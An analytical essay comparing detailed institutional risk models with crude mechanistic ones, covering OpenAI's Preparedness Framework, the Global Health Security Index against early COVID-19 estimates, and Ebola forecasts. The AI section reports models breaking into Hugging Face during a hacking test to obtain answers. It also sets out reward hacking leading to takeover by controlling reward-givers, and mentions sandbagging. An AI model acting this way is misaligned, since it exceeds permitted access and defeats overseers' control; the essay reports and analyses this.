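# When detailed institutional models of AI risk predict worse than crude mechanistic ones

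## Detailed models, crude models and what it means for one to lose

A risk model is a simplified account of how a harm could happen, used to estimate how likely, how large or how soon it will be. Governments, central banks and large companies usually build detailed models. They split the danger into indicators, sectors or steps, fill in each one with data or expert judgment, and combine the entries into a score, a forecast or a list of precautions. Other forecasters build sparse mechanistic models, which use a handful of parameters to describe a single causal process, such as contagion or compound growth, and follow it forward. These models look crude next to the institutional ones because they leave out nearly everything that specialists know about the subject.

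Detailed models often predict better than crude ones, but statisticians have known for decades that extra detail can make predictions worse. This problem is pressing for artificial intelligence because a model with many parameters needs many examples to estimate them, and there are very few past examples of the harms people most want to forecast.

### A hazard table and a claim about scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a small detailed model, a table that the company uses to decide what safeguards a new AI system needs. The table lists three categories of dangerous ability: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and automating AI research itself. Each category has two capability thresholds at which OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards. A system reaches the High threshold if it significantly worsens an existing danger, and the Critical threshold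 if it creates an unprecedented one. For each threshold, the table gives the harm OpenAI fears and the precautions it would take. In cybersecurity, for instance, a system is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, and OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The table contains no probabilities, but it rests on a prediction that severe harm will come through one of the listed abilities and that tests will reveal the ability before the harm arrives.

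The crude model needs only one process. Developers train AI systems by rewarding them for high scores, but a score never quite matches the result the developers wanted. Training strengthens whatever raises the score. As a system grows more capable, it therefore gets better at both the intended task and reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as earning high reward in training without achieving the intended outcome. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made an early version of this argument in *Without specific countermeasures*. She started from the route to very powerful AI that she considered most straightforward, in which human feedback trains one network on a wide variety of tasks. She concluded that this route probably ends in an AI takeover, because controlling the people who assign rewards is a way to get high reward.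 Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported in November that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training by human feedback, sees a high risk of such a takeover within three years, for much the same reasons.

The claim has perhaps three parameters: how far the score departs from the intention, how capable the system is, and how reliably people notice the difference. Nobody has good values for them, so the claim predicts a direction but not a date. Christiano's figure of three years needs a separate estimate of how fast capability is growing. There is some support for the direction. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models, during a test of hacking skill, had broken into the company Hugging Face to get the answers, though OpenAI had loosened the models' guardrails for the test.

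### What an institution wants from a model

The table and the claim about scores compete as forecasts, but the table is also part of how a company makes decisions. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. An auditor can therefore ask afterwards who judged a system to be below a threshold and who accepted that judgment. The categories also divide up responsibility. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it moved the risk of AI-driven persuasion out of the table and left it to other policies, including its rules for model behavior and its limits on political campaigning. That decision was at least as much about who should handle the problem as about how large the problem was.

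In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The company notes that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the legal one depends on thresholds of computing power set in law. Having two sets of definitions for the same systems suggests that prediction is not their only purpose.

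The company's stated purpose is more modest. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it created the Preparedness Framework as a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning its response. That makes the table more of a plan than a forecast. An institutional model can be useful even if it forecasts poorly, just as a fire plan can be useful without predicting when the next fire will start.

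But these duties affect what goes into the model. An institution that must defend every entry will find it easier to add a row than to explain a missing one, and it will favor quantities it can measure. OpenAI makes measurability one of five conditions for entry to its main table. It lists deliberate underperformance in safety tests and the undermining of safeguards separately, as research topics, because they do not yet meet the conditions. Both behaviors affect whether the tests in the main table can be trusted.

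### Simple rules with no mechanism

There is plenty of evidence that simple methods beat complicated ones, and much of it has nothing to do with mechanisms. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021), a study of financial regulation, discusses an investor who splits money equally among N assets. Harry Markowitz devised a more sophisticated method in 1952, though he divided his own retirement savings equally. His method requires estimates of each asset's expected return and of how the returns vary together. For 25 assets, that means 350 estimates, while equal division requires none. In one simulation cited in the study, the complex rules needed more than 250 years of monthly data to outperform equal division.

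Psychologists have found the same pattern. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe a rule for guessing which of two cities has more people. The user goes through yes-or-no clues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, in order of how often each has been right. The user chooses based on the first clue that separates the two cities and ignores the rest. Decision theorists who heard about the rule expected it to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together. It did better than regression on average across 20 studies.

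The result of a later comparison on the same task depended on how the methods were tested. Other researchers compared the one-clue rule with a neural network and similar methods, and found that the complex methods did better once they had learned from more than about 40% of the cities. But the researchers had scored every method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which favors memorization. Brighton repeated the comparison as an out-of-sample test, which uses only data that played no part in building the model, and the rule did better at every sample size.

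Having a football team does not make a city populous, and equal division is not a theory of asset prices, so the success of these rules supports only simplicity. A fair test of a sparse mechanistic model therefore also needs a naive baseline, which is a forecast with no mechanism, such as "no change" or "the present trend continues". Such baselines are harder to beat than they look. Aikman and colleagues cite comparisons in which a simple time-series model sometimes predicted better than sophisticated models with many more variables. If a crude mechanistic model beats a detailed one but a straight-line extrapolation beats both, the result is evidence for simplicity and against the mechanism.

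### Why the wrong curve can win

Statistics offers an exact account of how leaving things out can help. Let h be the true relation between two quantities, and let f be the curve that a forecaster fits to one noisy sample. Another sample would have given a slightly different f. Call the average of all these fitted curves m. The gap between f and the truth then has two parts:

f − h = (f − m) + (m − h)

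Square both sides and average over all possible samples. The cross term vanishes, because f − m averages to zero, and the random error in any new observation adds a last term. The result is

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is m − h, the error that averaging over more samples does not remove. It arises when a model is too simple to match the true shape. Variance is the average squared distance between f and m, and it measures how much the forecast depends on the particular sample. The remaining error is noise, which no model can remove.

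Aikman and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Gigerenzer and Brighton about daily temperatures over a year. The true pattern is a cubic curve (a polynomial of degree 3), and a forecaster fits polynomials of various degrees to 30 noisy observations. Higher degrees always fit those observations more closely, but the cubic predicts the whole year best, and error climbs from degree 4 onward. The tenth-degree polynomial has no bias, because it becomes a cubic if seven of its coefficients are zero. With so few observations, though, the estimates of those seven coefficients are never zero, and the curve follows the noise. The quadratic (degree 2) predicts better than the tenth-degree polynomial, even though it cannot take the true shape.

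Aikman and colleagues describe the underlying temperatures as London's, but in Gigerenzer and Brighton's original example the cubic curve gives the temperatures of an invented place. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore knew the true curve and could measure bias. For London's real temperatures in 2000, a polynomial of degree 4 predicted best.

A standard result for least-squares fitting is that a model's variance, averaged over the observed days, equals the noise variance times the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations. With 30 observations, that is 3/30, or 0.10, of the noise variance for the quadratic and 11/30, or 0.37, for the tenth-degree curve. The quadratic wins as long as its squared bias is below the difference, about 0.27 of the noise variance. With 300 observations the difference shrinks to 0.027, so a quadratic that won with 30 observations may lose.

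A crude model can also lose when the sample is small. An online teaching demonstration from Imperial College London fits polynomials to 12 points from a more complicated pattern and checks them against 18 others. The tenth-degree curve has a mean squared error of 17 on the points it was fitted to and 5,096 on the new ones. On the new points, the fourth-degree curve has an error of about 1,200, and a straight line, the crudest candidate, has an error of about 8,500.

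The lesson applies only partly to risk models. The polynomials don't describe mechanisms. In many institutional models, experts supply the entries, so variance comes more from the choice of experts than from a sample of observations. Averaging over more experts reduces this variance. If all the experts share a mistaken assumption, the resulting error is bias, and adding experts or rows will not remove it.

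### When the process itself changes

The polynomial example also assumes that tomorrow's temperatures come from the same curve as yesterday's. The economist Frank Knight, whom Aikman and colleagues quote, gave the bursting of bottles in a champagne factory as a case where this kind of assumption is safe, because the factory can count its losses and next year's will look much the same. Financial crises are less regular. Default rates on corporate bonds between 1920 and 2011 show long quiet periods and then sudden clusters of failures. Statisticians call it a structural break when the process itself changes, so that relations estimated from past data no longer hold. A longer record lowers variance but makes a model slower to adjust after a break.

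A forecast that the present trend will continue must fail when the trend turns, but a forecaster who knows the mechanism behind the trend may be able to predict when it will turn. This works only if the mechanism still holds after the turn. In economics it may not, because people's beliefs shape the outcome and beliefs change. Aikman and colleagues suspect that few economic relationships are fundamentally stable.

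The forecaster also has to pick the right mechanism, which mostly means finding the driving variable, the quantity that accounts for most of the difference between possible outcomes. In exponential growth, this is usually the doubling time. Something that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while something that doubles every four months grows eightfold, so an error of a factor of two in the doubling time becomes a factor of eight after one year and 64 after two. The same error in the starting value stays a factor of two. But if the doubling time is one of fifty equally weighted indicators in an index, moving it from the worst possible rating to the best shifts the total by only 2% of the scale. The decisive fact is then hidden in the total unless someone runs a sensitivity analysis, which varies each input to see how much the result moves.

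### Three ways to lose

The simplest way for a model to lose is to be less accurate than another model in an out-of-sample test. But accuracy alone can mislead when the event is rare. If a crisis happens one year in twenty, forecasting "no crisis next year" every year is right 95% of the time but never predicts a crisis.

A model can also lose if its warning comes later than its rival's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI corrected that estimate only after the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it has also begun to rewrite its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023.

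A model can also lose by leading to a worse decision, even if it is more accurate. Suppose a precaution costs one hundredth of the harm it would prevent, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. If the true chance is 3%, a crude model that estimates 30% leads to the right choice, while a detailed model that estimates 0.8% leads to the wrong one despite being much closer. Exaggerating a risk is also harmful where precautions are expensive, which is why Aikman and colleagues graded bank capital rules on five criteria, including how much idle capital each rule required. They recommend using simple methods to complement complex ones, and the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board (2019) cautioned against going too far in either direction.

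A good decision sometimes needs very little forecasting. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model in development, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. For the three and a half weeks in between, the company did not know whether Astra had reached the threshold, but it had a plan for handling that uncertainty.

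## COVID-19 in early 2020: preparedness scores and official ratings against a three-number estimate

In October 2019, two months before Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, two American research organizations published a detailed model of how ready each country was for an epidemic. In January 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London used a two-line calculation to estimate how many people in Wuhan were already ill. Because the two models measured different things, they can be compared directly only on how soon each country found its first case.

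### A score built from 140 questions

*Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) scored 195 countries from 0 to 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran the project. Researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit collected the data by answering 140 questions about each country, most of them yes or no, such as whether the law requires a prescription for antibiotics. The answers feed into 85 subindicators, then 34 indicators, then six categories. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries chose the weights.

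| Category | Weight | United States | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the emergence or release of pathogens | 16.3% | 83.1 | 55.0 |
| Early detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 36.7 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 58.1 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 45.2 |
| Commitments to international norms | 15.8% | 85.3 | 59.4 |
| Risk environment (politics, society, infrastructure) | 12.8% | 78.2 | 77.2 |
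| Overall | 100% | 83.5 | 54.0 |

The United States came first and the United Kingdom second, with a score of 77.9. New Zealand tied for 35th place. The average score was 40.2, and Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared.

The researchers used only public information, which makes the scores easy to check. But a country whose laboratories could run the required tests would get a "no" if it had not published that fact. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with a United Nations measure of online government services, compared with 0.44 for national income per person. Cameron and colleagues themselves suggested that governments that put more online gave the researchers more evidence to find. Part of a high score may therefore reflect how much a government publishes online.

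### Official ratings from January to March

Once the outbreak had begun, health agencies rated the danger in words. On January 23, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) put the risk at very high in China, high in the surrounding region and moderate worldwide. A few days later it changed the worldwide rating to high and called "moderate" an error. It declared an international emergency on January 30 and raised the worldwide rating to very high on February 28.

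The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control rated the risk to people in Europe as low on February 14 and as moderate to high on March 2. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) called the risk to the American public low on January 21, when it announced the country's first case. It still considered the immediate risk low in late February, although Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned on February 25 that the virus would spread more widely in the country and that only the timing was uncertain.

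None of these ratings came with a probability or a number of cases, so it is hard to say whether they were wrong. The European and American ratings mostly described the risk at that moment, and an average American's chance of catching the virus in January was low. Messonnier could expect an epidemic without contradicting her agency's statement that the immediate risk was low. But an infection that spreads from person to person can go from rare to common in weeks, so a rating of present risk was a poor guide to how long people had to prepare.

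### Estimating an outbreak from its travelers

In *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020) estimated how many people there were already ill. By January 16, Chinese authorities had confirmed 41 cases in the city. Thailand had found two more cases in travelers from Wuhan, and Japan had found one. Few residents of Wuhan fly abroad in any given week, so if infected people were as likely to travel as anyone else, these three cases implied that many more people in the city were infected.

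The calculation, which the Imperial team published on January 17, needs three numbers besides the count of exported cases. About 3,301 international passengers left Wuhan each day, the airport served 19 million people, and an infected person had about 10 days in which to travel before doctors detected the illness. The method is then

chance that a case turns up abroad = (3,301 ÷ 19,000,000) × 10 ≈ 0.001737, or 1 in 576

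total cases = 3 ÷ 0.001737 ≈ 1,727

Subtracting the three travelers from this result and rounding down gives 1,723, the published estimate. It covers cases with symptoms by January 12 that were serious enough for hospital care, so it leaves out mild infections.

All three numbers were uncertain. The 10-day window added an incubation period of five or six days, based on the related diseases SARS and MERS, to the four or five days between first symptoms and detection. Shortening the window to eight days raises the estimate to 2,155. Counting only the 11 million residents of the city proper, instead of the whole metropolitan area, lowers the estimate to 996. The calculation also assumes that infection and travel were unrelated. If, for instance, wealthier people were more exposed to the virus and also flew more, the true total would be smaller.

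The number of exported cases mattered at least as much as any of these. Imai and colleagues had released a first version a day earlier that gave 1,149 without the second Thai case, so one extra traveler raised the estimate by half. With only one exported case, the estimate would have been 574 (95% confidence interval 31 to 2,530). That interval includes the official count of 41, so a single traveler would not have been enough to show that the count was far too low.

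With three travelers, the interval ran from 427 to 4,471, which is very imprecise because the top is more than ten times the bottom. But even the bottom was about ten times the number of confirmed cases, so the practical conclusion was the same anywhere in the interval. Imai and colleagues recommended testing all patients hospitalized with pneumonia or severe respiratory disease in the Wuhan area and in other well-connected Chinese cities. They added that sustained spread between people should not be ruled out.

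Later evidence favors the estimate over the naive baseline of taking the confirmed count at face value. Imperial College London noted on January 22 that China's confirmed total had risen tenfold in under a week, to 440. New infections alone could not easily explain such a fast increase. In February, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention reviewed the country's confirmed cases and dated the first symptoms of 757 of them to January 10 or earlier. That is fewer than the estimated 1,723 but well inside the interval, and the review could count only patients whom doctors had eventually tested or diagnosed.

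The calculation showed that the outbreak was much larger than it looked, but a forecast also needs a growth rate, which the method could not yet provide. In a second report, also called *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), the Imperial team estimated a total of 4,000 cases by January 18, with a range from 1,000 to 9,700. The team warned readers not to conclude that the outbreak had doubled in six days, because exported cases were still few and reports of them arrived late.

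### High scores and high death rates

The first researchers to compare the index with the course of the pandemic found that it did badly. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues made the only direct comparison of the index with the travel mechanism. They measured how long each country took to find its first case, up to February 20, 2020, when every country's first case was linked to travel from China. A country's risk of importing the virus from China explained about 65% of the variation. Neither the index nor a similar set of scores from WHO's country evaluations explained much more.

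The mechanistic estimate clearly did better here, though the task suited it. A country that receives more infected travelers has more chances to find one, even if its laboratories are mediocre. The index was meant to measure how well a country detects a disease after it arrives, but the date of the first detected case depends on both the number of infected arrivals and the country's ability to detect them.

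Haider and colleagues also looked at deaths per million people up to March 11 and July 1. Higher scores were weakly correlated with more deaths (0.31). In a regression, each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths, while the index had no significant effect.

In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ranked 36 members of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests as of May 15, 2020. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands, which ranked third in the index, came last. Countries with better index scores tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.41 between the index and performance.

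The data behind this ranking were poor. Recoveries counted for a quarter of it, and the recorded recovery rate was 124% in New Zealand and less than 1% in the United Kingdom. Countries also counted tests differently. The difference in deaths, 495 per million in the United Kingdom and about four in New Zealand, is harder to attribute to poor data, but by mid-May the virus had been spreading in some countries for much longer than in others.

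*Global Health Security Index not a proven surrogate for health systems capacity* (2022) used later data from 195 countries and also linked higher scores to more cases and deaths. It reports about 157,000 additional cases for each point on the index. That figure is too large to be a rate, so it must refer to national totals, which depend heavily on population. The paper also found that countries with higher scores had vaccinated a larger share of their people, which a measure of preparedness should predict.

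In Europe, the relationship between preparedness scores and death rates reversed over time, so a researcher's conclusion about the index would have depended on the month. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates.

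### Correcting for age and missing deaths

Two biases could make a good index look bad. Countries with strong health systems tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 killed mainly old people. These countries also count their deaths more completely. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to remove both biases from a comparison of 183 countries.

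To account for undercounting, they used excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number. To account for age, they calculated how many people would have died in each country if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. They then divided the country's excess deaths by that number. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice as many excess deaths as expected from its age structure and American death rates.

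Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly higher excess mortality before the age correction (a correlation of 0.11) and lower excess mortality after it (−0.39). With national income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The United States remained an exception, with only the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

This is the best evidence in the index's favor, but it has the serious weakness that the result depends on which model of excess deaths a reader trusts. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center at the University of Washington, which has to model excess deaths where records are incomplete. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates from WHO and *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. They point out, perhaps rightly, that those estimates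 rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which would bring back some of the undercounting.

The main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, which the GHS Index team expanded to 171 questions after the pandemic had begun, so its scores can't fairly be treated as predictions. Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 2019 edition and got nearly identical results, which largely answers this objection. Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, two of the index's three leaders, co-wrote the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

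### Islands and borders

After the correction for age, the index still performed differently on islands than elsewhere. Across 145 non-island countries and territories, the correlation between index scores and age-adjusted excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 was −0.53. After adjustment for income, a score five points higher went with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. Across 49 islands, scores had no reliable relationship with excess mortality. Islands had somewhat lower scores on average but far fewer excess deaths, about 59 per 100,000 compared with 155 elsewhere. Combining the two groups makes the index look worse than it was for most of the world and hides its failure on islands.

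Border control is an obvious candidate for the missing variable. An island can shut out a virus by closing a few airports and ports, and a country that keeps the virus out has less need of hospital beds or emergency plans. The index's indicator for trade and travel restrictions made up only about 2% of the total score, and countries scored higher on it if they had not imposed such restrictions because of disease. This followed the International Health Regulations, the treaty behind many of the indicators, which aims to control disease without disrupting trade and traffic.

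Members of the index's team found some support for the idea in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues). They linked island status to 51 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people in the first 100 days after a country's first case, and to 121 fewer after 500 days. Higher scores on the travel indicator were associated with more deaths at 100 days, but the association was no longer statistically significant by 500 days.

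They chose which parts of the index to include by repeatedly dropping the least significant ones until about two-thirds of the remaining coefficients were significant. This procedure can fit noise, and they ran no out-of-sample test. Ledesma and colleagues examined the travel indicator separately and found no relationship with deaths.

Being an island is also an imperfect measure of border control. The United Kingdom is an island state that did badly in the spring of 2020. Many other islands are small and remote, so fewer infected people would have arrived even with open borders. A proper test would need to isolate when each country closed its borders, and none of these analyses did. Border control was probably part of the missing explanation, but the evidence so far is mostly about geography.

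### Trust and effective government

Another explanation is that the index measured what governments could do, not whether they would do it or whether people would cooperate. The strongest evidence is the index's own risk environment category, which covers politics, society and infrastructure, and which the expert panel had given the lowest weight. In the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, this category had a correlation of −0.59 with the mortality ratio, the strongest of the six categories. It was also the only one whose relationship with deaths held when the analysis switched to WHO's and *The Economist*'s estimates.

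Within that category, government effectiveness correlated more strongly with the mortality ratio (−0.60) than public confidence in government did (−0.37), and both associations remained significant after adjustment for income. Trust in medical advice from the government showed no relationship after that adjustment. Rose and colleagues found that less perceived corruption, less polarization and more social cohesion were all associated with fewer deaths. But they also linked better scores for political and security risk to more deaths, the reverse of what Ledesma and colleagues found for the same indicator. The two teams used different death estimates and adjusted for different things, so their conflicting results are a reason not to read much into any single coefficient.

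Trust could also be partly a result of the pandemic. People are likely to lose confidence in a government that handles an outbreak badly, so a survey taken in 2021 would reflect both earlier trust and the effect of the failure on it. Measures from before 2020 avoid this problem, but they still can't separate the effect of trust from the effects of the many other things that well-governed countries have in common.

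Trust could barely change a country's score, whatever its true effect. Public confidence in government was one of five parts of an indicator worth 19% of a category worth 12.8% of the total. If the five parts counted equally, going from no confidence to complete confidence would have added about half a point out of 100. By the same reasoning, government effectiveness, one of seven parts of another indicator, could add about 0.4 points. The index included two of the strongest candidates for a driving variable, but their weights were so small that they had almost no effect on the ranking.

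### Whether an index should predict

Some of the index's defenders reject the test altogether. In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue that a count of deaths on a single date measures success poorly. It leaves out economic and social disruption and differences between groups within a country, and it combines phases of the pandemic that called for different policies. They add that comparing countries at one moment is a weak way to find out what an emergency plan achieves.

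Rose and colleagues mainly argue that preparedness scores exist to find gaps that a country can fill and to help donors decide where to send money. They consider laboratories and plans necessary for a good response but not sufficient, because leaders must use them and the public must cooperate. They compare the index to an inventory of fire alarms and evacuation plans, which does not show whether people will leave the building when the alarm rings.

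This is a fair account of how governments use such tools. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, may have asked too much when it treated the failure to predict as grounds for a fundamental reassessment. But the index also ranked countries and labeled the top group "most prepared", which a reader would naturally take to mean that those countries would cope better.

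If the listed capacities were necessary, countries that lacked them should not have done well. New Zealand scored 36.7 for detection and reporting, below the world average of 41.9, but had one of the lowest death rates in the comparison by Abbey and colleagues. It may have had capacities that it had not published. Rose and colleagues cite press reports of another explanation, that New Zealand designed its strategy to avoid relying on the areas the index had identified as weak. If so, the index was useful to New Zealand as a list of gaps, even though it underestimated that country's performance more than any other's.

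Stoto and colleagues also explain why such an index is unlikely to give leadership and trust much weight, even if they matter most. Countries can hold each other to building a laboratory or publishing an emergency plan, but not to having good leaders or a trusting public.

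## Epidemic forecasts: when adding detail helped and when the simple curve failed

An epidemic forecast needs a growth rate, which the estimate from exported cases lacked, and it must also account for what will stop the growth. Crude models have often predicted growth correctly over the next few weeks but badly misjudged when it would end.

### The basic epidemic model

Most mechanistic forecasts build on a model that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a population of N people into three groups, the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), and follows the flow from each group to the next:

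dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the share of infected people who stop being infectious each day. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity.

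At the start of an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt = (β − γ)I. Its solution is exponential growth, I(t) = I(0)e^((β − γ)t), with a doubling time of 0.693/(β − γ).

Suppose people stay infectious for 10 days on average, so γ is 0.1. If R0 is 1.5, infections grow by about 5% a day, and 100 infections become about 40,000 after 120 days. If R0 is 1.6, infections grow by about 6% a day, and the same 100 become about 134,000. A 7% error in R0 therefore more than triples the forecast, while a 7% error in the starting count changes it by only 7%.

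In the model, infections begin to fall only when the susceptible share of the population drops below 1/R0. For an R0 of 1.5, that happens after a third of the population has caught the disease. Keeping β constant amounts to assuming that people go on meeting, nursing and burying one another as before, however many of them die.

### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

By the end of August 2014, WHO had counted 3,685 cases of Ebola in West Africa. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the CDC used a spreadsheet to project the epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone. They added an incubation period to the basic model and grouped patients by whether they were in hospital, at home with precautions against spread, or at home without them. But they treated each country as a single population, and the risk of transmission stayed constant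 unless the user moved patients between these groups.

The spreadsheet projected about 550,000 cases by January 20, 2015, if nothing changed. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that the true number of cases was 2.5 times the reported number, which raised the projection to 1.4 million. The epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. That count also omits unreported cases, so the fair comparison is with the 550,000, which was 19 times the final count even though the projection left out Guinea and the count included it.

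The model did well over short periods. About two weeks after the last data the team used, its estimate was 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. The problem was extending the same growth for months. Going from the 8,000 cases projected for the end of September to 550,000 in January requires cases to double about every 18 days. With a doubling time of 30 days, the January figure would have been about 106,000, a bigger change than the whole correction for unreported cases makes.

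The projection of 1.4 million cases assumed no additional interventions and no change in community behavior, so CDC's defense is that it was never a prediction. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out their plans. They also cautioned that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months.

The same spreadsheet projected that if, by late December, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that reduced transmission, the epidemic would be almost over by January 20. It also estimated the effect of delay. In one scenario, a program that began on September 23 led to a peak of 1,335 new cases a day. Starting a month later raised the peak to 4,178, and starting two months later led to 10,184 new cases a day by January 20, the last day in the model. A forecaster who only extends a line through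 past counts cannot make this comparison, because the line does not represent how isolating patients affects transmission.

Governments did act, but it is uncertain how much the projection contributed. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) calls the early projections instrumental in prompting the response, but for this it cites CDC's own modelers, who also judged their work favorably in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, 2016). Officials may have seen earlier results, but the US government and international organizations had already announced commitments to help by the time CDC published the figure of 1.4 million, so the published figure cannot have caused them.

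The condition attached to the projection was also unrealistic, because people who see their neighbors die of Ebola are unlikely to carry on as before, even without foreign help. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (January 2015) attributed the change in the agency's estimates to treatment units, home-care kits, community education and changes in behavior. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015) found that cases declined in many areas in December, as more beds became available. Because these changes overlapped, it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

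Other modelers besides CDC's also overestimated the epidemic. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 publications and found that 18 of 22 forecasts that assumed no new measures were too high. The model in *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* allowed for some new measures and was still too pessimistic. It showed no peak by the end of December, and the paper concluded that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to halt the epidemic.

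Chretien and colleagues found that the number of parameters in a model had no significant effect on its accuracy. Forecasts that restrained growth, for instance by letting transmission decay over time, had about 90% less error. Some forecasters had already tried to model the causes of such a slowdown. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, a study from October 2014, let rates of hospitalization and safe burial change over time.

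Many modelers were also too confident. Some fitted their models to the running total of cases instead of to each week's new cases. Each total includes the cases already counted in earlier ones, so the errors are not independent, and the data look more informative than they are. In the studies that Chretien and colleagues reviewed, confidence intervals for R0 were about 85% narrower when modelers used running totals. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, warned that common fitting methods could produce large errors and also hide them.

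The CDC projection failed as a forecast but was much better as advice, since it supported isolating patients rapidly and showed why waiting would do serious harm.

### Eight teams and four invented epidemics

Nobody can rerun the 2014 epidemic without the international response, so in 2015 a program led by the US National Institutes of Health tested forecasters on invented epidemics in the RAPIDD challenge. The organizers used a detailed simulation of households in Liberia to generate four outbreaks, then added gaps and errors to the data. Sixteen academic and government groups formed eight teams, which made forecasts at five points in each outbreak without seeing one another's individual predictions.

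The simplest models had two parameters and the most complex had 27. Viboud and colleagues compared them with a baseline that predicted each week's cases from the three weeks before it. They also combined the eight forecasts, giving more weight to models whose earlier forecasts had been accurate. The table shows the average percentage error in forecasts of new cases one to four weeks ahead.

| Invented outbreak | Median of the eight models | Weighted combination | Baseline |
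|---|---|---|---|
| 1: controlled, detailed data | 24% | 9% | 31% |
| 2: controlled, intermediate data | 48% | 40% | 37% |
| 3: controlled, poor data | 63% | 46% | 124% |
| 4: uncontrolled, poor data | 24% | 13% | 35% |
| All four | 40% | 27% | 57% |

The combination was more accurate overall than any single model, although the baseline did slightly better in the second outbreak. Viboud and colleagues found no relationship between a model's complexity and its accuracy. One two-parameter model, from Imperial College London, was among the two most accurate, while another, from Arizona State University, was the least accurate.

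The Arizona State team fitted an S-shaped curve to each outbreak from its first week onward, so the early weeks constrained the forecast long after conditions had changed. The Imperial team let the reproduction number drift over time and used only recent data. After the challenge, the Arizona State team added a third parameter that allowed early growth to be slower than exponential, and its forecasts improved significantly.

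Eight teams are too few to settle whether complexity helps, especially since they also differed in skill and in the time they spent. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of complexity, because a model with few adjustable parameters can contain a lot of fixed detail. Viboud and colleagues add that health officials generally need complex models to compare interventions or forecast for small areas. Only one team, which simulated individual people, consistently provided forecasts for each county.

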